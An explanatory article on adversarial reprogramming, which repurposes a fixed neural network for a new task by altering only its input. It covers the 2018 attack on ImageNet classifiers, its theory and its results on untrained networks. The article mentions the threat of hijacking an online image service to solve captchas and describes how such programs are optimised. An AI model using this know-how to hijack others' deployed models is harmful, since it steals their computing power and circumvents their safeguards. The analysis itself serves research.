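# Why neural networks can be reprogrammed and when reprogramming fails

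## What does it mean to reprogram a neural network?

Reprogramming a neural network means getting it to perform a new task by changing only its input. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) introduced the technique as an attack in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*. They took networks that recognise objects in photographs and got them to count squares and read handwritten digits by putting a specially computed border around pictures of each. One of their worries was that someone could steal computing power by making the image classifier behind an online photo service solve captchas, the picture puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups. Researchers have since also used the technique for more benign purposes, such as reusing an expensive model when there is little data for the new task. *Model Reprogramming* (Chen, 2022) traces that line of work back to the 2018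 attack.

A neural network is a large formula, arranged in layers, with adjustable numbers called weights. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants called biases, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. A classifier is a network that outputs a probability for each label in a list. Its input might be the pixel values of a photograph, and its answer is the label with the highest probability.

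Training sets a network's weights by lowering a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right answers low probability. The gradient of the loss shows, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. An optimiser nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this many thousands of times. Reprogramming relies on the fact that the loss also has a gradient with respect to the input pixels, so an optimiser can hold the weights fixed and adjust the pixels instead.

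### An input map, a fixed model and an output map

Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, put the definition in one line. A network computes some function F, and somebody wants a different function G. To reprogram the network is to find two maps, h_in and h_out, such that

G ≈ h_out ∘ F ∘ h_in

The symbol ∘ chains functions from right to left. The input map h_in turns an input of the new task into one F accepts, F runs unchanged, and the output map h_out turns F's output into an answer to the new task. Both maps should be simple and need little computation, because a sufficiently complex h_in could solve the new task without F.

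The network that computes F is the source model, and the task its makers trained it for is the source task. G is the target task (the "adversarial task" in the first papers). In the 2018 experiments, h_in pastes a small image into the middle of a larger learned pattern, the same pattern for every image. That pattern is the program. The output map is a label mapping, a rule that reads the source model's labels as answers to the target task, and Elsayed and colleagues fixed it by hand beforehand. All the learning therefore goes into the program, which they wrote as

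P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

Here W is an array of adjustable numbers, as large as the source model's input image and with three colour values per pixel. M is a mask that holds 0 wherever the small image will sit and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry. The function tanh squeezes every entry into the range between −1 and 1, the same range as the rescaled photographs on which the source models trained. Because tanh(0) is 0, the program is blank where the small image goes. (The authors didn't need the mask. They used it so that the program would be easier to look at.) The picture that enters the source model is then

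X_adv = X̃ + P

where X̃ is the small image padded out with zeros to full size. Training the program means choosing W to minimise

−log Pr(h(y) | X_adv) + λ‖W‖²

over the training images of the target task. In this formula y is the correct answer for an image and h(y) is the source label, or set of labels, that stands for it. The first term is large when the source model gives that label low probability. The second penalises large entries in W, with λ setting how heavily, to discourage a program that fits quirks of the training images.

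Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) use a slightly plainer training loop in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*. The loop starts from a blank program. For each image in a batch from the target task, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the frame, then averages these gradients across the batch. It moves every program pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that should reduce the average loss, and clips any value outside the permitted range. It checks the loss after each pass through the data and returns the best program at the end. The gradients can conflict in the averaging step, because a pixel change that helps one image may hurt another and all the images share one program.

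After training, the reprogrammer only has to do one addition and one look-up in the label mapping for each new image. The source model does the rest of the computation.

### Counting squares with an object classifier

The simplest target task in the 2018 paper was counting squares. Elsayed and colleagues generated images of 36 by 36 pixels, each containing one to ten white squares with black borders. Each square measured 9 by 9 pixels and sat at one of 16 grid positions. The source models were classifiers for ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 object labels, and they took images of 299 by 299 pixels as input. With the small image in the centre, the surrounding frame has 88,105 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the program consists of 264,315 adjustable values.

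They mapped the first ten ImageNet labels to the numbers 1 to 10. The third label is "white shark" and the tenth is "ostrich", so the source model is correct if its top answer is "white shark" for an image with three squares and "ostrich" for an image with ten. The labels are unrelated to the counts, so the optimiser had to find a frame that makes the unchanged source model produce these answers. They ran the optimiser for 100,000 steps for most of the models, then sampled 100,000 images and compared the answers with the true counts.

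Designers can freely choose which source labels stand for the target labels, and later researchers made this choice less arbitrary. Of the rules in *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming* (2024), random label mapping is the closest to the 2018 practice. It pairs each target label with a randomly selected source label and ignores the rest. Frequent label mapping pairs labels greedily, based on how often the model predicts each source label for each class of target images. Iterative label mapping repeats the pairing after every pass through the data, because the model's predictions shift as the program changes. A target label can also have several source labels. In Chen's example, a medical classifier averages the probabilities of "tench", "goldfish" and "hammerhead" to get the probability of an autism diagnosis.

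### The 2018 results

Elsayed and colleagues tried to reprogram six ImageNet classifiers for three target tasks. The tasks were counting, classifying handwritten digits from MNIST, and classifying small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, whose classes include aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Each task has ten possible answers, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The table gives reprogramming accuracy, the percentage of test inputs that the source model answers correctly with the program in place.

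| Source model | Counting squares | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception V3 | 99.93 | 97.53 | 69.11 |
| Inception V4 | 99.99 | 96.46 | 66.83 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94 | 97.44 | 67.19 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63 | 95.34 | 62.10 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43 | 96.64 | 63.01 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66 | 94.96 | 58.58 |

Accuracy was close to perfect on counting and good on digits. Digit accuracy was about the same on the training and test images, so the programs had not just memorised examples. The digit result also held up when the pixels of the digits were shuffled, and when the network was an Inception V3 that had gone through adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed images). Accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10, where the scores were compared with those of a typical fully connected network, which makes no use of the two-dimensional layout of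 an image. Chen calls these first accuracies "mediocre", which is fair for CIFAR-10 but a bit harsh for the other two tasks.

Later methods do far better than these founding results. *You Only Reprogram Once* (Li, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) uses ResNet-18, a smaller ImageNet classifier than any of the six above. With random one-to-one labels and a long-trained program, ResNet-18 reaches 63.0% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the 2018 models. The paper's new method gets 86.2% from the same network, and 95.3% from a larger one that had been trained on Instagram images. This method leaves the input pattern at its starting value, so the gain doesn't come from training the program. It replaces the hand-made label mapping with a linear formula, fitted to the target data, that uses all 1,000 of the source model's output scores. It also enlarges the small photographs before framing them, so the new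 readout may not explain the whole gain. Still, the comparison suggests that the source model's outputs already contained a good deal of information about cats and trucks, and that a fixed list of ten labels discarded much of it.

### How reprogramming differs from its relatives

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network gets it wrong. The attacker makes the alteration for one particular input and, in a targeted attack, chooses the wrong answer in advance. A reprogrammer computes the program once, applies it to images whose correct labels (such as the number of squares in each) they don't know, and reads the answers from the source model's outputs.

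Universal perturbations are closer to reprogramming. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found single patterns that change the label a classifier gives to most photographs they are added to. On six networks, the patterns changed the labels of 78 to 94% of images that had not been used to compute them. They altered no pixel value by more than 10, while the largest value in an image averages about 250. A program is also one pattern for many inputs, and Zheng and colleagues treat it mathematically as a universal perturbation. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counted any change of label as a success, and on the network they examined most closely, the perturbed images mostly ended up under a few dominant labels. A program that did this would be useless, because it has to keep the ten classes of the target task apart and send each to its own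 label, which is much harder to do with one fixed pattern. However, a program can be large and conspicuous. Elsayed and colleagues also got nearly invisible programs to work, at lower accuracy.

Like reprogramming, fine-tuning adapts an existing network to a new task, but it does so by training some or all of the weights further. An outsider using someone else's service can't do this because they can't change the model. Fine-tuning also leaves the model changed, whereas a reprogrammed ImageNet classifier returns to its original task once the frame is removed. Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, describe the contrast as fitting the task to the model instead of fitting the model to the task. They count the learned and written prompts of language models as reprogramming too, because the weights stay fixed and only the input changes.

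### Expressivity or trainability?

In their 2018 paper, Elsayed and colleagues couldn't tell why programs did worse on CIFAR-10 than on digits, or why they did poorly on most networks with random, untrained weights. Perhaps no frame would make the source model sort the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. That would be a limit of expressivity, the range of functions that programs can produce. Or perhaps good frames exist and the optimiser failed to find one, which would be a problem of trainability.

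Their numbers are at least evidence against a third explanation, too little data. A program that had overfitted for lack of data would do well on its training images and badly on new ones. On CIFAR-10, the programs classified only 60 to 73% of their training images correctly, at most four percentage points above their test scores.

Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, give the question a precise form for source models that output only a label. Let R be the error rate of the reprogrammed model on the target task, R_best the lowest error rate that any permitted pair of input and output maps achieves, and R* the lowest that any classifier at all could achieve. Then

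R − R* = (R − R_best) + (R_best − R*)

The second bracket is the expressivity limit, which no amount of data or computing can remove. Ye and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the first bracket is at most η plus a term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows. Here η is how much worse the optimiser's solution does on the training data than the best permitted one, so a large η means there is a trainability problem.

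They also built a case small enough to set η to zero. Their source model recognised upright handwritten digits, and the target task was to say whether a digit turned by 90 degrees was odd or even. The input map could apply any of four rotations, and the output map could assign "odd" or "even" to the ten digit labels in any of 1,024 ways. With so few combinations, they could find the best one exactly. It had an error rate of 0.98%, and 50 examples were enough to find it. With relabelling alone, the error was 44.2% with 50 examples and 39.8% with 3,200. Because the search was exact and the data was plentiful, nearly all of the remaining error came from limited expressivity.

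Nobody can search the 264,315 continuous values of an ImageNet frame in this way. A high score is still conclusive, because a program that works proves both that one exists and that the optimiser can find it. The scores of 59 to 69% on CIFAR-10 prove only that programs at least that good exist. Showing that no better program exists requires a theorem about the source model, and showing that the optimiser missed one requires a better program, constructed by hand or found by another method.

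## How can changing only the input change the task?

A program is the same for every input, so it isn't obvious how it could change what a network does with each one. In a linear model, putting the same frame around a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 7 can only push both answers in the same direction, which is why nobody can reprogram a linear model.

### The linear case

A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Elsayed and colleagues split the input of such a model into the data x and the program p, and split the weights into the matching parts v and u. The output is then

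v · x + u · p

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The data appear only in the left-hand term and the program only in the right-hand one. Whatever program the reprogrammer picks, v · x remains the same function of the data, and the program just adds a constant to it. That can make a classifier favour one label over another. But if the model scores picture A above picture B with one program, it scores A above B with every program. Adding more linear layers doesn't help, because a chain of linear functions is itself linear.

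Reprogramming needs the data and the program to interact, unlike an ordinary adversarial attack, which needs only a shift to push one picture across a decision boundary. Elsayed and colleagues note that attacks based on linear approximations of a network are enough to cause high error rates.

### One nonlinear step is enough

The nonlinear function in most image networks is the relu, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. Take a tiny network with a single data value x, which is either −1 or 1, and two program values p1 and p2:

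f(x) = relu(x + p1) − relu(x + p2)

| Program (p1, p2) | f(−1) | f(1) | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, −2) | 0 | 1 | output rises with x |
| (−2, 0) | 0 | −1 | output falls with x |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | output ignores x |

With the program (0, −2), the right-hand relu receives −3 or −1 and outputs 0 either way, so the network computes relu(x). With (−2, 0), the left-hand relu always outputs 0, so the network computes −relu(x). The weights are the same in both cases. Without the relus, f(x) would be (x + p1) − (x + p2) = p1 − p2, which doesn't depend on x.

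Adding one more program value, p3, turns this into a proper classifier. Let g(x) = f(x) + relu(p3) − ½, where a positive g(x) means "yes". With the program (0, −2, 0), the network classifies 1 as yes and −1 as no. The program (−2, 0, 1) reverses these outputs. p3 only shifts the output, as in a linear model, while p1 and p2 determine how the network processes x.

### A program acts as a set of biases

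The same thing happens in the first layer of a large network. If W is the layer's table of weights and b its list of biases, the numbers that go into the relus are

W(x + p) + b = Wx + (b + Wp)

Running the network with the program p is the same as running it without a program but with first-layer biases b + Wp. A neuron's bias sets how strongly the data must drive it before it switches on. A very negative bias keeps the neuron off for every picture, while a very positive one keeps it on, so it behaves like part of a linear model. With a bias in between, the neuron responds to some pictures and not others. By changing the biases, the program selects which existing weights take part in the computation, and for which inputs.

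Elsayed and colleagues correctly describe their programs as equivalent to a first-layer bias, but in their networks most of the interaction between program and data probably happens in later layers. Each first-layer neuron takes input from a small patch of the picture. If the patch is in the middle of the small image, it contains none of the frame, so the program doesn't change the neuron's bias. If the patch contains only frame, the neuron's output is the same for every small image. The frame and the data first interact in neurons whose patches cross the edge of the small image, and then in later layers, where neurons combine information from wider areas.

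The reprogrammer also can't choose just any biases, only those of the form b + Wp, where W is fixed. If one program value p fed both relus in the tiny network above, then f(x) = relu(x + p) − relu(x + p) = 0 for every p, and no program could produce the two useful bias patterns. In general, a program with d values can move the biases in at most d independent directions, however many neurons there are. ResNet-50, for example, turns the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image into 802,816 first-layer outputs, so even a program covering the whole image could produce only a small fraction of the possible bias patterns. Pixel values also have a limited range, so the program can't change a neuron's bias much if the neuron has small weights on the frame.

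### What free biases can do

How much could someone do if they could set every bias freely? Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, proved that they could do almost anything, given enough neurons. Their network has one hidden layer, meaning a layer between input and output:

y(x) = Σ aᵢ relu(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The weights aᵢ and wᵢ are random numbers from a fixed range, and only the biases bᵢ are adjustable. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, any error tolerance and any probability of failure, there is a finite width at which, except with that probability, some choice of biases brings the network within the tolerance of the function for every input in the set.

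The proof works by switching neurons off. Older theorems show that a modest network with well-chosen weights can approximate the function. A random layer that is wide enough almost certainly contains, for each neuron in that modest network, a neuron with nearly the same weights. These neurons get the biases they need, and all the others get biases so negative that they never switch on. The remaining neurons form a close copy of the modest network.

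The theorem guarantees that a suitable width exists, but the widths its proof gives are enormous. The bound requires at least 8.34 × 10¹² neurons for a 90% chance of imitating a network with one input, three hidden neurons and one output, with each parameter matched to within 0.05. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the bound massively overestimates the widths that work in practice.

Their experiments are more encouraging. They froze the random weights of one network with 32,000 hidden neurons and learned a separate set of biases for each of seven image tasks, including handwritten digits, clothing, and characters from the Ethiopic and Vai scripts. Each task used 28 by 28 greyscale images in ten classes. The network did about as well as a fully trained network of the same size on most of the tasks, and was significantly worse only on KMNIST, which contains classical Japanese characters.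 It had 32,000 adjustable numbers per task, while the fully trained network had about 25 million.

Williams and colleagues also tested whether learned biases work as switches. On MNIST digits, using 10,000 hidden neurons, they compared the biases with learned masks, which can only turn each neuron on or off. The masks reached 91.9% accuracy and the biases 93.4%, so switching alone achieves most of the accuracy on this task, and finer adjustment of the biases adds a little. The two methods used overlapping but different sets of neurons. The masks kept about 4,500, while the biases used more. When the researchers removed every neuron whose output varied little from image to image under the learned biases, about 6,200 remained and accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

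The fixed weights still matter. In recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in as input, learned biases could reproduce a target oscillation only if the random weights were large enough. Fully trained networks with the same number of adjustable values didn't have this requirement.

None of this transfers directly to programs, because learning every bias gives much more freedom than choosing one input. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so adding one fixed pattern to every image would have given the researchers 784 numbers to choose rather than 32,000. Each number would also have shifted the biases of all 32,000 neurons at once. The proof requires switching off each unwanted neuron separately, which a single pattern generally can't do.

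Wp can equal any list of biases if the program has at least as many values as the first layer has neurons, every neuron receives the whole program, the weights are random, and the program's values can be as large as necessary. Real image classifiers don't meet these conditions. Englert and Lazić proved a theorem about programs themselves for random two-layer networks, and theorems about soft prompts (learned vectors placed before a transformer's input) deal with a similar restriction in language models.

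Even if the right biases exist, an optimiser might not find them. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026) treats the expressive power of biases as established but describes the dynamics of training them as largely unexplored. Its main result is that these dynamics depend on activation codes, the lists of which neurons are on for each input. With one hidden layer, this is because a small change to a neuron's bias affects the output only for inputs that switch the neuron on, so a training step for one picture changes the answers to other pictures through the neurons they share. Programs are harder to train in this respect because changing one program value changes many biases together.

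### Does a program have room for a whole task?

Without looking inside the network, we can also ask whether a program is big enough to specify a task. If a 28 by 28 digit sits in the middle of a 224 by 224 colour image, it takes up 2,352 of the image's 150,528 values and leaves 148,176 for the program. At 8 bits each, that is 1,185,408 bits.

Now suppose that the target task is to give 60,000 images (the size of the MNIST training set) completely arbitrary labels from a list of ten. There are 10^60,000 ways to do this, and picking one of them takes 60,000 × log₂ 10 bits, or about 199,000. With a fixed source model and label mapping, each program produces exactly one labelling. If there were fewer programs than labellings, some labellings would be impossible for any source model whatsoever. But the program has about six times as many bits as it needs, so counting rules nothing out here. It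 would start to do so at about 357,000 images, or if the frame had fewer than about 8,300 colour pixels. (Free choice of which ten of 1,000 source labels to use adds only about 100 bits.)

Having enough bits doesn't prove that a working program exists, because many programs may produce the same labelling. The linear model is the extreme case. With two labels, it answers "yes" when its output is above zero. The data terms put the 60,000 images in a fixed order, and the program can only move the cut-off along that order. So there are at most 60,001 labellings, and 16 bits are enough to pick one, although the program has 1.19 million.

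The bound also applies to a much harder problem than most reprogrammers face, since they need only one particular labelling, usually one that gives similar images the same label. If the source model's outputs already separate the ten digits well, a tiny program might be enough. Elsayed and colleagues found that very small programs still worked on MNIST, though with lower accuracy.

### Does depth make networks easy to reprogram?

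Elsayed and colleagues gave a theoretical reason why their results should not be too surprising. They cited *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016), which found that the number of distinct output patterns along a path through input space can grow exponentially with a network's depth. If this held for ImageNet classifiers, small changes to the program could produce a huge variety of behaviour.

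A relu network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off. So as the input moves along a straight line, the output is made of straight pieces, with possible bends where neurons switch. One layer can fold the line over itself and the next can fold the result again, so the number of pieces can double with each layer. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes an earlier construction that does this, making a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth from only 3n + 4 neurons.

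Raghu and colleagues studied random networks to learn how typical ones behave. They tracked how the length of a path changes as it passes through the layers. For relu layers of k neurons with random weights of variance σ²/k, they proved a lower bound on the expected length that is multiplied by roughly σ√(k/(k+1)) at each layer. The bound grows exponentially with depth when this factor is above 1.

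One of their experiments comes fairly close to reprogramming. They fixed 15 inputs, moved the first-layer weights around a circle, and counted the different ways the network sorted the inputs into two classes. The count grew exponentially with depth. As in reprogramming, the inputs stayed fixed while one thing they all share changed, but here that was the weights, which a reprogrammer can't change. The networks also had large random weights and used hard tanh, a nonlinear function that levels off at both ends, instead of the relu.

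Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, found that the theorem for relu networks was missing a factor of 2 in the denominator, and the original authors confirmed the error. At the usual starting scale for relu networks, σ = √2, the published formula multiplies the lower bound on length by about 1.41 per layer, while the corrected one multiplies it by about 0.71. A shrinking lower bound doesn't settle whether the path grows, so Hanin and colleagues calculated the expected length and found that it shrinks slightly with depth.

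Exponential growth does occur in other settings. Multiplying every weight and bias in a relu network by c multiplies the length by c once per layer. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) also reports exponential growth for deep random networks in a "chaotic" regime, and proves that in shallow networks with tanh-like functions the length can grow only as the square root of the width. The claim in the 2018 paper is therefore defensible, because it included the words "depending on network hyperparameters", but it doesn't describe relu networks as people normally initialise them.

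Length is only a proxy for the number of pieces, but in randomly initialised networks that number doesn't grow exponentially with depth either. Hanin and Rolnick proved that the average number of pieces along a line segment is proportional to the number of neurons. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner, 2025) sharpens this result for very wide networks with one input and one output, where the expected number of pieces is about one per neuron. Adding a little random noise to the sawtooth network's weights and biases also destroys most of the teeth.

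Reprogrammers mostly care about trained networks, for which the evidence is mixed. Raghu and colleagues saw no exponential growth in path length in a CIFAR-10 network at the start of training, but it appeared later as the weights grew. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, shortened the path again, and the ImageNet classifiers in the 2018 experiments all use it. Hanin and Rolnick counted the pieces in fully connected networks learning MNIST and found that the number stayed close to the number of neurons throughout training. *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions* (2023) reports the same for networks of three widths. These findings are compatible because a curve can get longer without gaining more bends.

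The depth argument therefore deserves little weight, though its weakness isn't evidence against reprogramming. A program can vary in 148,176 dimensions, not just along one line. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that with N neurons and d input dimensions, the average number of on-off patterns is at most roughly Nᵈ/d!. This limit doesn't depend on depth, but it is still enormous when d is large. We also can't tell from the number of patterns whether any of them sends all the 3s to one label and all the 7s to another.

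In Elsayed and colleagues' 2018 experiments, extra depth didn't obviously make reprogramming work better. Trained ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers had broadly similar scores on each task. When the researchers tried to reprogram untrained versions of the same networks to read digits, the 50-layer network reached 93.3% accuracy, the 101-layer network 17.6%, and the 152-layer network 10.3%, which is no better than guessing.

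## Can an untrained image network be reprogrammed?

An untrained image network can sometimes be reprogrammed, even though its weights are still random and it has learned nothing that a program could reuse. Most of the first attempts failed, and later papers repeated that reprogramming usually fails without training. But in 2022, Englert and Lazić proved that good programs exist for random two-layer networks, and they reprogrammed random versions of several large image classifiers to classify handwritten digits with about 90% accuracy. A plain linear classifier is slightly more accurate on the same digits, so it isn't clear that the random networks contribute much.

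### The early failures

Elsayed and colleagues repeated their MNIST digit experiment with random weights instead of trained ones. Inception V3 reached 45.4% accuracy, Inception V4 18.6% and Inception-ResNet V2 11.4%. Guessing would give about 10%. Of the three ResNets, only the 50-layer one came close to its trained version, with 93.3% accuracy.

The researchers concluded that the source task matters for reprogramming, but the result puzzled them. Others had shown that random networks have a rich structure and can even serve as generative models of images, so a program should have been able to use that structure. They also suggested that the random weights might simply be badly scaled.

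Zheng and colleagues had even less success. They tried to reprogram untrained versions of two ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and EfficientNet, to classify MNIST digits and handwritten Chinese digits. They trained each program on 5,000 images and tested it on 1,000. AlexNet classified 20.5% of the MNIST digits and 28.7% of the Chinese digits correctly. EfficientNet scored 11.8% and 9.0%, the same as before they trained the program. With ImageNet weights, EfficientNet reached 90.6% and 98.1%.

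The 50-layer ResNet reached 93.3%, so at least one random network can be reprogrammed. But it wasn't clear whether that network was a fluke or the others had failed for a fixable reason.

### A program that switches off half the neurons

Englert and Lazić first studied a network simple enough for a proof. It has d input values and one hidden layer of k neurons, and it computes

N(x) = Σ aⱼ relu(wⱼ · x)

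Each entry of the weight vectors wⱼ is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Each output weight aⱼ is either 1/√k or −1/√k, with equal probability. The network's answer is the sign of N(x).

The target task is to tell a noisy pattern from its negative. The pattern φ is a list of d values, each either 1/√d or −1/√d, which makes it a corner of a d-dimensional cube. Each example starts as φ multiplied by its class y, chosen at random as 1 or −1, and by a radius ρ, which sets the size of the data. The sign of each value is then flipped independently with probability ½ − τ. With τ = ½ there is no noise, and as τ approaches 0 the examples become almost pure noise. MNIST inspired this model, because most pixels in its digits are almost fully black or white.

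The reprogrammer adds a program p to every example. Here p overlaps the data instead of framing it. Like any program, p gives each neuron a bias, in this case wⱼ · p.

Some neurons are already useful for the task. Suppose that wⱼ · φ is positive, so the neuron tends to switch on for class 1. If aⱼ is also positive, the neuron correctly raises the output for class 1, and if aⱼ is negative, it wrongly lowers the output. In general, a neuron helps when aⱼ(wⱼ · φ) is positive and hurts when it is negative. With random weights, about half the neurons are of each kind, and their effects roughly cancel out.

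So the program should leave the helpful neurons alone and silence the others. Englert and Lazić choose p so that

- wⱼ · p = 0 for every helpful neuron
- wⱼ · p = −√(d/m) for every unhelpful neuron

where m is the number of unhelpful neurons. These are k linear equations in d unknowns. If k is no greater than d, random weight vectors are linearly independent with probability 1, so the equations have a solution. Nobody has to run an optimiser, although the reprogrammer does need to know all the first-layer weights, the signs of the output weights and the pattern φ.

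The program doesn't need extreme values if the network is much narrower than its input. The program's Euclidean length is then close to √d, so a typical entry has a magnitude of about 1. As the network's width k approaches the input dimension d, the equations become nearly degenerate and the program can get much larger.

### A network with four neurons

This example uses hand-picked weights to keep the arithmetic easy. Let d = k = 4, and let neuron j read only input value j, with weight 1. The output weights are (1, −1, −1, 1)/2 and the pattern is φ = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2. There is no noise and the radius is 1, so the only inputs are φ and −φ.

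| Neuron | Output weight | Switches on for | Effect on the output | Program value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +½ | class 1 | up, correct | 0 |
| 2 | −½ | class −1 | down, correct | 0 |
| 3 | −½ | class 1 | down, wrong | −1.41 |
| 4 | +½ | class −1 | up, wrong | −1.41 |

Without a program, the input φ switches on neurons 1 and 3. Each passes on ½, so the output is ½ × ½ − ½ × ½ = 0. The input −φ switches on neurons 2 and 4, whose contributions also cancel. The network outputs 0 for both classes, so its output doesn't distinguish them.

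With two unhelpful neurons, the formula gives each a bias of −√(4/2) ≈ −1.41, so the program is (0, 0, −1.41, −1.41). Neuron 3 now receives ½ − 1.41 for class 1 and stays off, and neuron 4 does the same for class −1. The output is +0.25 for φ and −0.25 for −φ, so the network classifies both correctly.

This tiny network is sensitive to noise. Flipping either of the first two input values brings the output back to 0, although flipping the third or fourth does no harm. In a wide random network, every neuron receives every input value and hundreds of helpful neurons contribute to the sum, so a few flips make little difference.

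### What the theorem requires

Englert and Lazić's Corollary 1 states that, as d grows, the expected accuracy of the programmed network gets as close to 100% as anyone likes. The width k has to grow as some power of d, without exceeding d. There are also growth conditions on the data:

- The radius ρ must grow more slowly than d/√k. A typical input to a neuron has size ρ/√d, while the bias on an unhelpful neuron is roughly −√(2d/k). If ρ is too large, the data overpower the bias and the unhelpful neurons switch back on.
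- The difficulty 1/τ must grow, but more slowly than √k. The helpful neurons produce a signal plus some random error, and the signal stands out more clearly when there are more of them.

A narrower network can therefore handle larger data, and a wider one can handle noisier data.

The theorem guarantees little at realistic sizes. A 224 by 224 colour image has d = 150,528 values. If a quarter of them are flipped, the constants in the proof mean that the network needs about 50,000 neurons before the theorem guarantees 90% accuracy, even with a small radius. The true requirement is probably far lower, since the proof uses loose bounds throughout.

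The task is also an easy one. Anyone who knows φ can solve it by computing φ · x and checking the sign, which is a linear classifier. In the proof, the helpful neurons together come close to computing this same quantity. So the program turns a random network into something like a linear classifier for a pattern of the reprogrammer's choice. No program could do that to a linear model, whose ordering of the inputs is fixed, but it is a long way from getting a random network to do sophisticated vision. The same paper extends the result to two round, overlapping clouds of points, which is again a task for a linear classifier. (It also proves that long training on certain data can block reprogramming.)

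Englert and Lazić have to set all the biases through a single input, and they can only guarantee this if there are at least as many input values as neurons (k ≤ d). Williams and colleagues need the opposite, because their theorem about free biases relies on a very wide layer. Real image classifiers such as ResNet-50 don't meet the k ≤ d condition.

### Batch normalisation in an untrained network

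All six of the realistic architectures that Englert and Lazić tested use batch normalisation, so they had to deal with it. A batch-normalisation layer keeps the signals passing through a network at a sensible scale. During training, it records a running mean and variance of the signals it receives. After training, it subtracts that mean and rescales by that variance, so that its outputs are centred on zero and have a standard spread.

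An untrained network has no recorded mean or variance. In the software that Englert and Lazić used, the mean starts at 0 and the variance at 1, so the layer subtracts 0 and divides by 1. The network therefore behaves as if it had no batch normalisation, even though its designers relied on it.

This could easily ruin reprogramming in a deep network. If each layer shrinks the signal to 80% of its size, only about one part in 70,000 is left after 50 layers. The gradient passes back through the same layers, so it would give the optimiser very little information. Signals that grow from layer to layer also cause trouble. This would be a trainability problem, which fits the 2018 guess about bad scaling.

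The repair needs only one forward pass. Englert and Lazić generated 50 images of random pixels and passed them through the network as a single batch. Each batch-normalisation layer recorded the mean and variance of its input and passed on a normalised output. Then they froze the whole network. The procedure changes no weights and uses no digits or labels, so it is still fair to call the network untrained.

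### Digit accuracy after the repair

They combined digits and programs in two ways. One was the frame from 2018, with the digit pasted into the middle of the program at various sizes. The other was a blend, in which they enlarged the digit to the full size of the program and computed

v × image + (1 − v) × program

where v is the weight of the image. At v = 0.046 the digit is only faintly visible.

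They mapped the ten digits to the first ten of the network's 1,000 labels and trained each program for 20 passes through the 60,000 MNIST training images. They did this five times per setting, with new random weights each time, and averaged the test accuracies. The table compares their results with those from 2018. The 2022 results for frames are from digits about a tenth as wide as the program, close to the 2018 proportions.

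| Untrained network | 2018, frame | 2022, frame | 2022, blend at v = 0.046 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNet-B0 | not tried | 88.5 | 91.8 |
| ResNet-50 | not tried | 67.2 | 91.1 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 17.6 | 78.3 | 90.9 |
| Inception V3 | 45.4 | 77.3 | 90.2 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 93.3 | 77.1 | 88.8 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 10.3 | 33.6 | 72.0 |

The 101-layer ResNet went from 17.6% to 78.3% with a frame and to 90.9% with a blend, so depth alone didn't cause its failure in 2018. The 152-layer network still does worse, and its results varied a lot between runs.

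Englert and Lazić describe the best of these accuracies as not much lower than those of trained networks, which is true in percentage points. But Inception V3 with random weights misclassifies 9.8% of the digits, about four times the trained version's error rate in 2018.

Blending probably works better because every first-layer neuron receives both the digit and the program, as in the theorem. With a frame, only the neurons at the edge of the digit receive both.

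Accuracy depends heavily on the weight v. At v = 0.001, the digit almost disappears and accuracy is close to chance. If v is too high, the program has too little influence, and at v = 0.46 accuracy falls to 56.7% for Inception V3 and 42.9% for the 101-layer ResNet. EfficientNet-B0 is an exception and does best at that weight, with 95.1%. Nobody has explained why this architecture is so easy to reprogram.

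### Was batch normalisation really the cause?

The repair is the most likely reason for the improvement, but the evidence is indirect. Englert and Lazić ran no control with the default batch-normalisation settings, so their results don't separate the effect of the repair from the effects of different software, starting weights and optimiser settings. Longer training doesn't explain the improvement, because the 2022 experiments used 20 passes through MNIST, while the settings that Elsayed and colleagues list for their untrained networks amount to 80 or more.

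Some results are hard to explain. The unrepaired 50-layer ResNet reached 93.3% in 2018, higher than the repaired network reached with either a frame or a blend. Either this network doesn't need the repair or something else in the 2018 set-up made up for its absence. AlexNet, which Zheng and colleagues failed to reprogram, predates batch normalisation, so missing records can't have been its problem. Its random weights might still have been badly scaled, but nobody seems to have checked.

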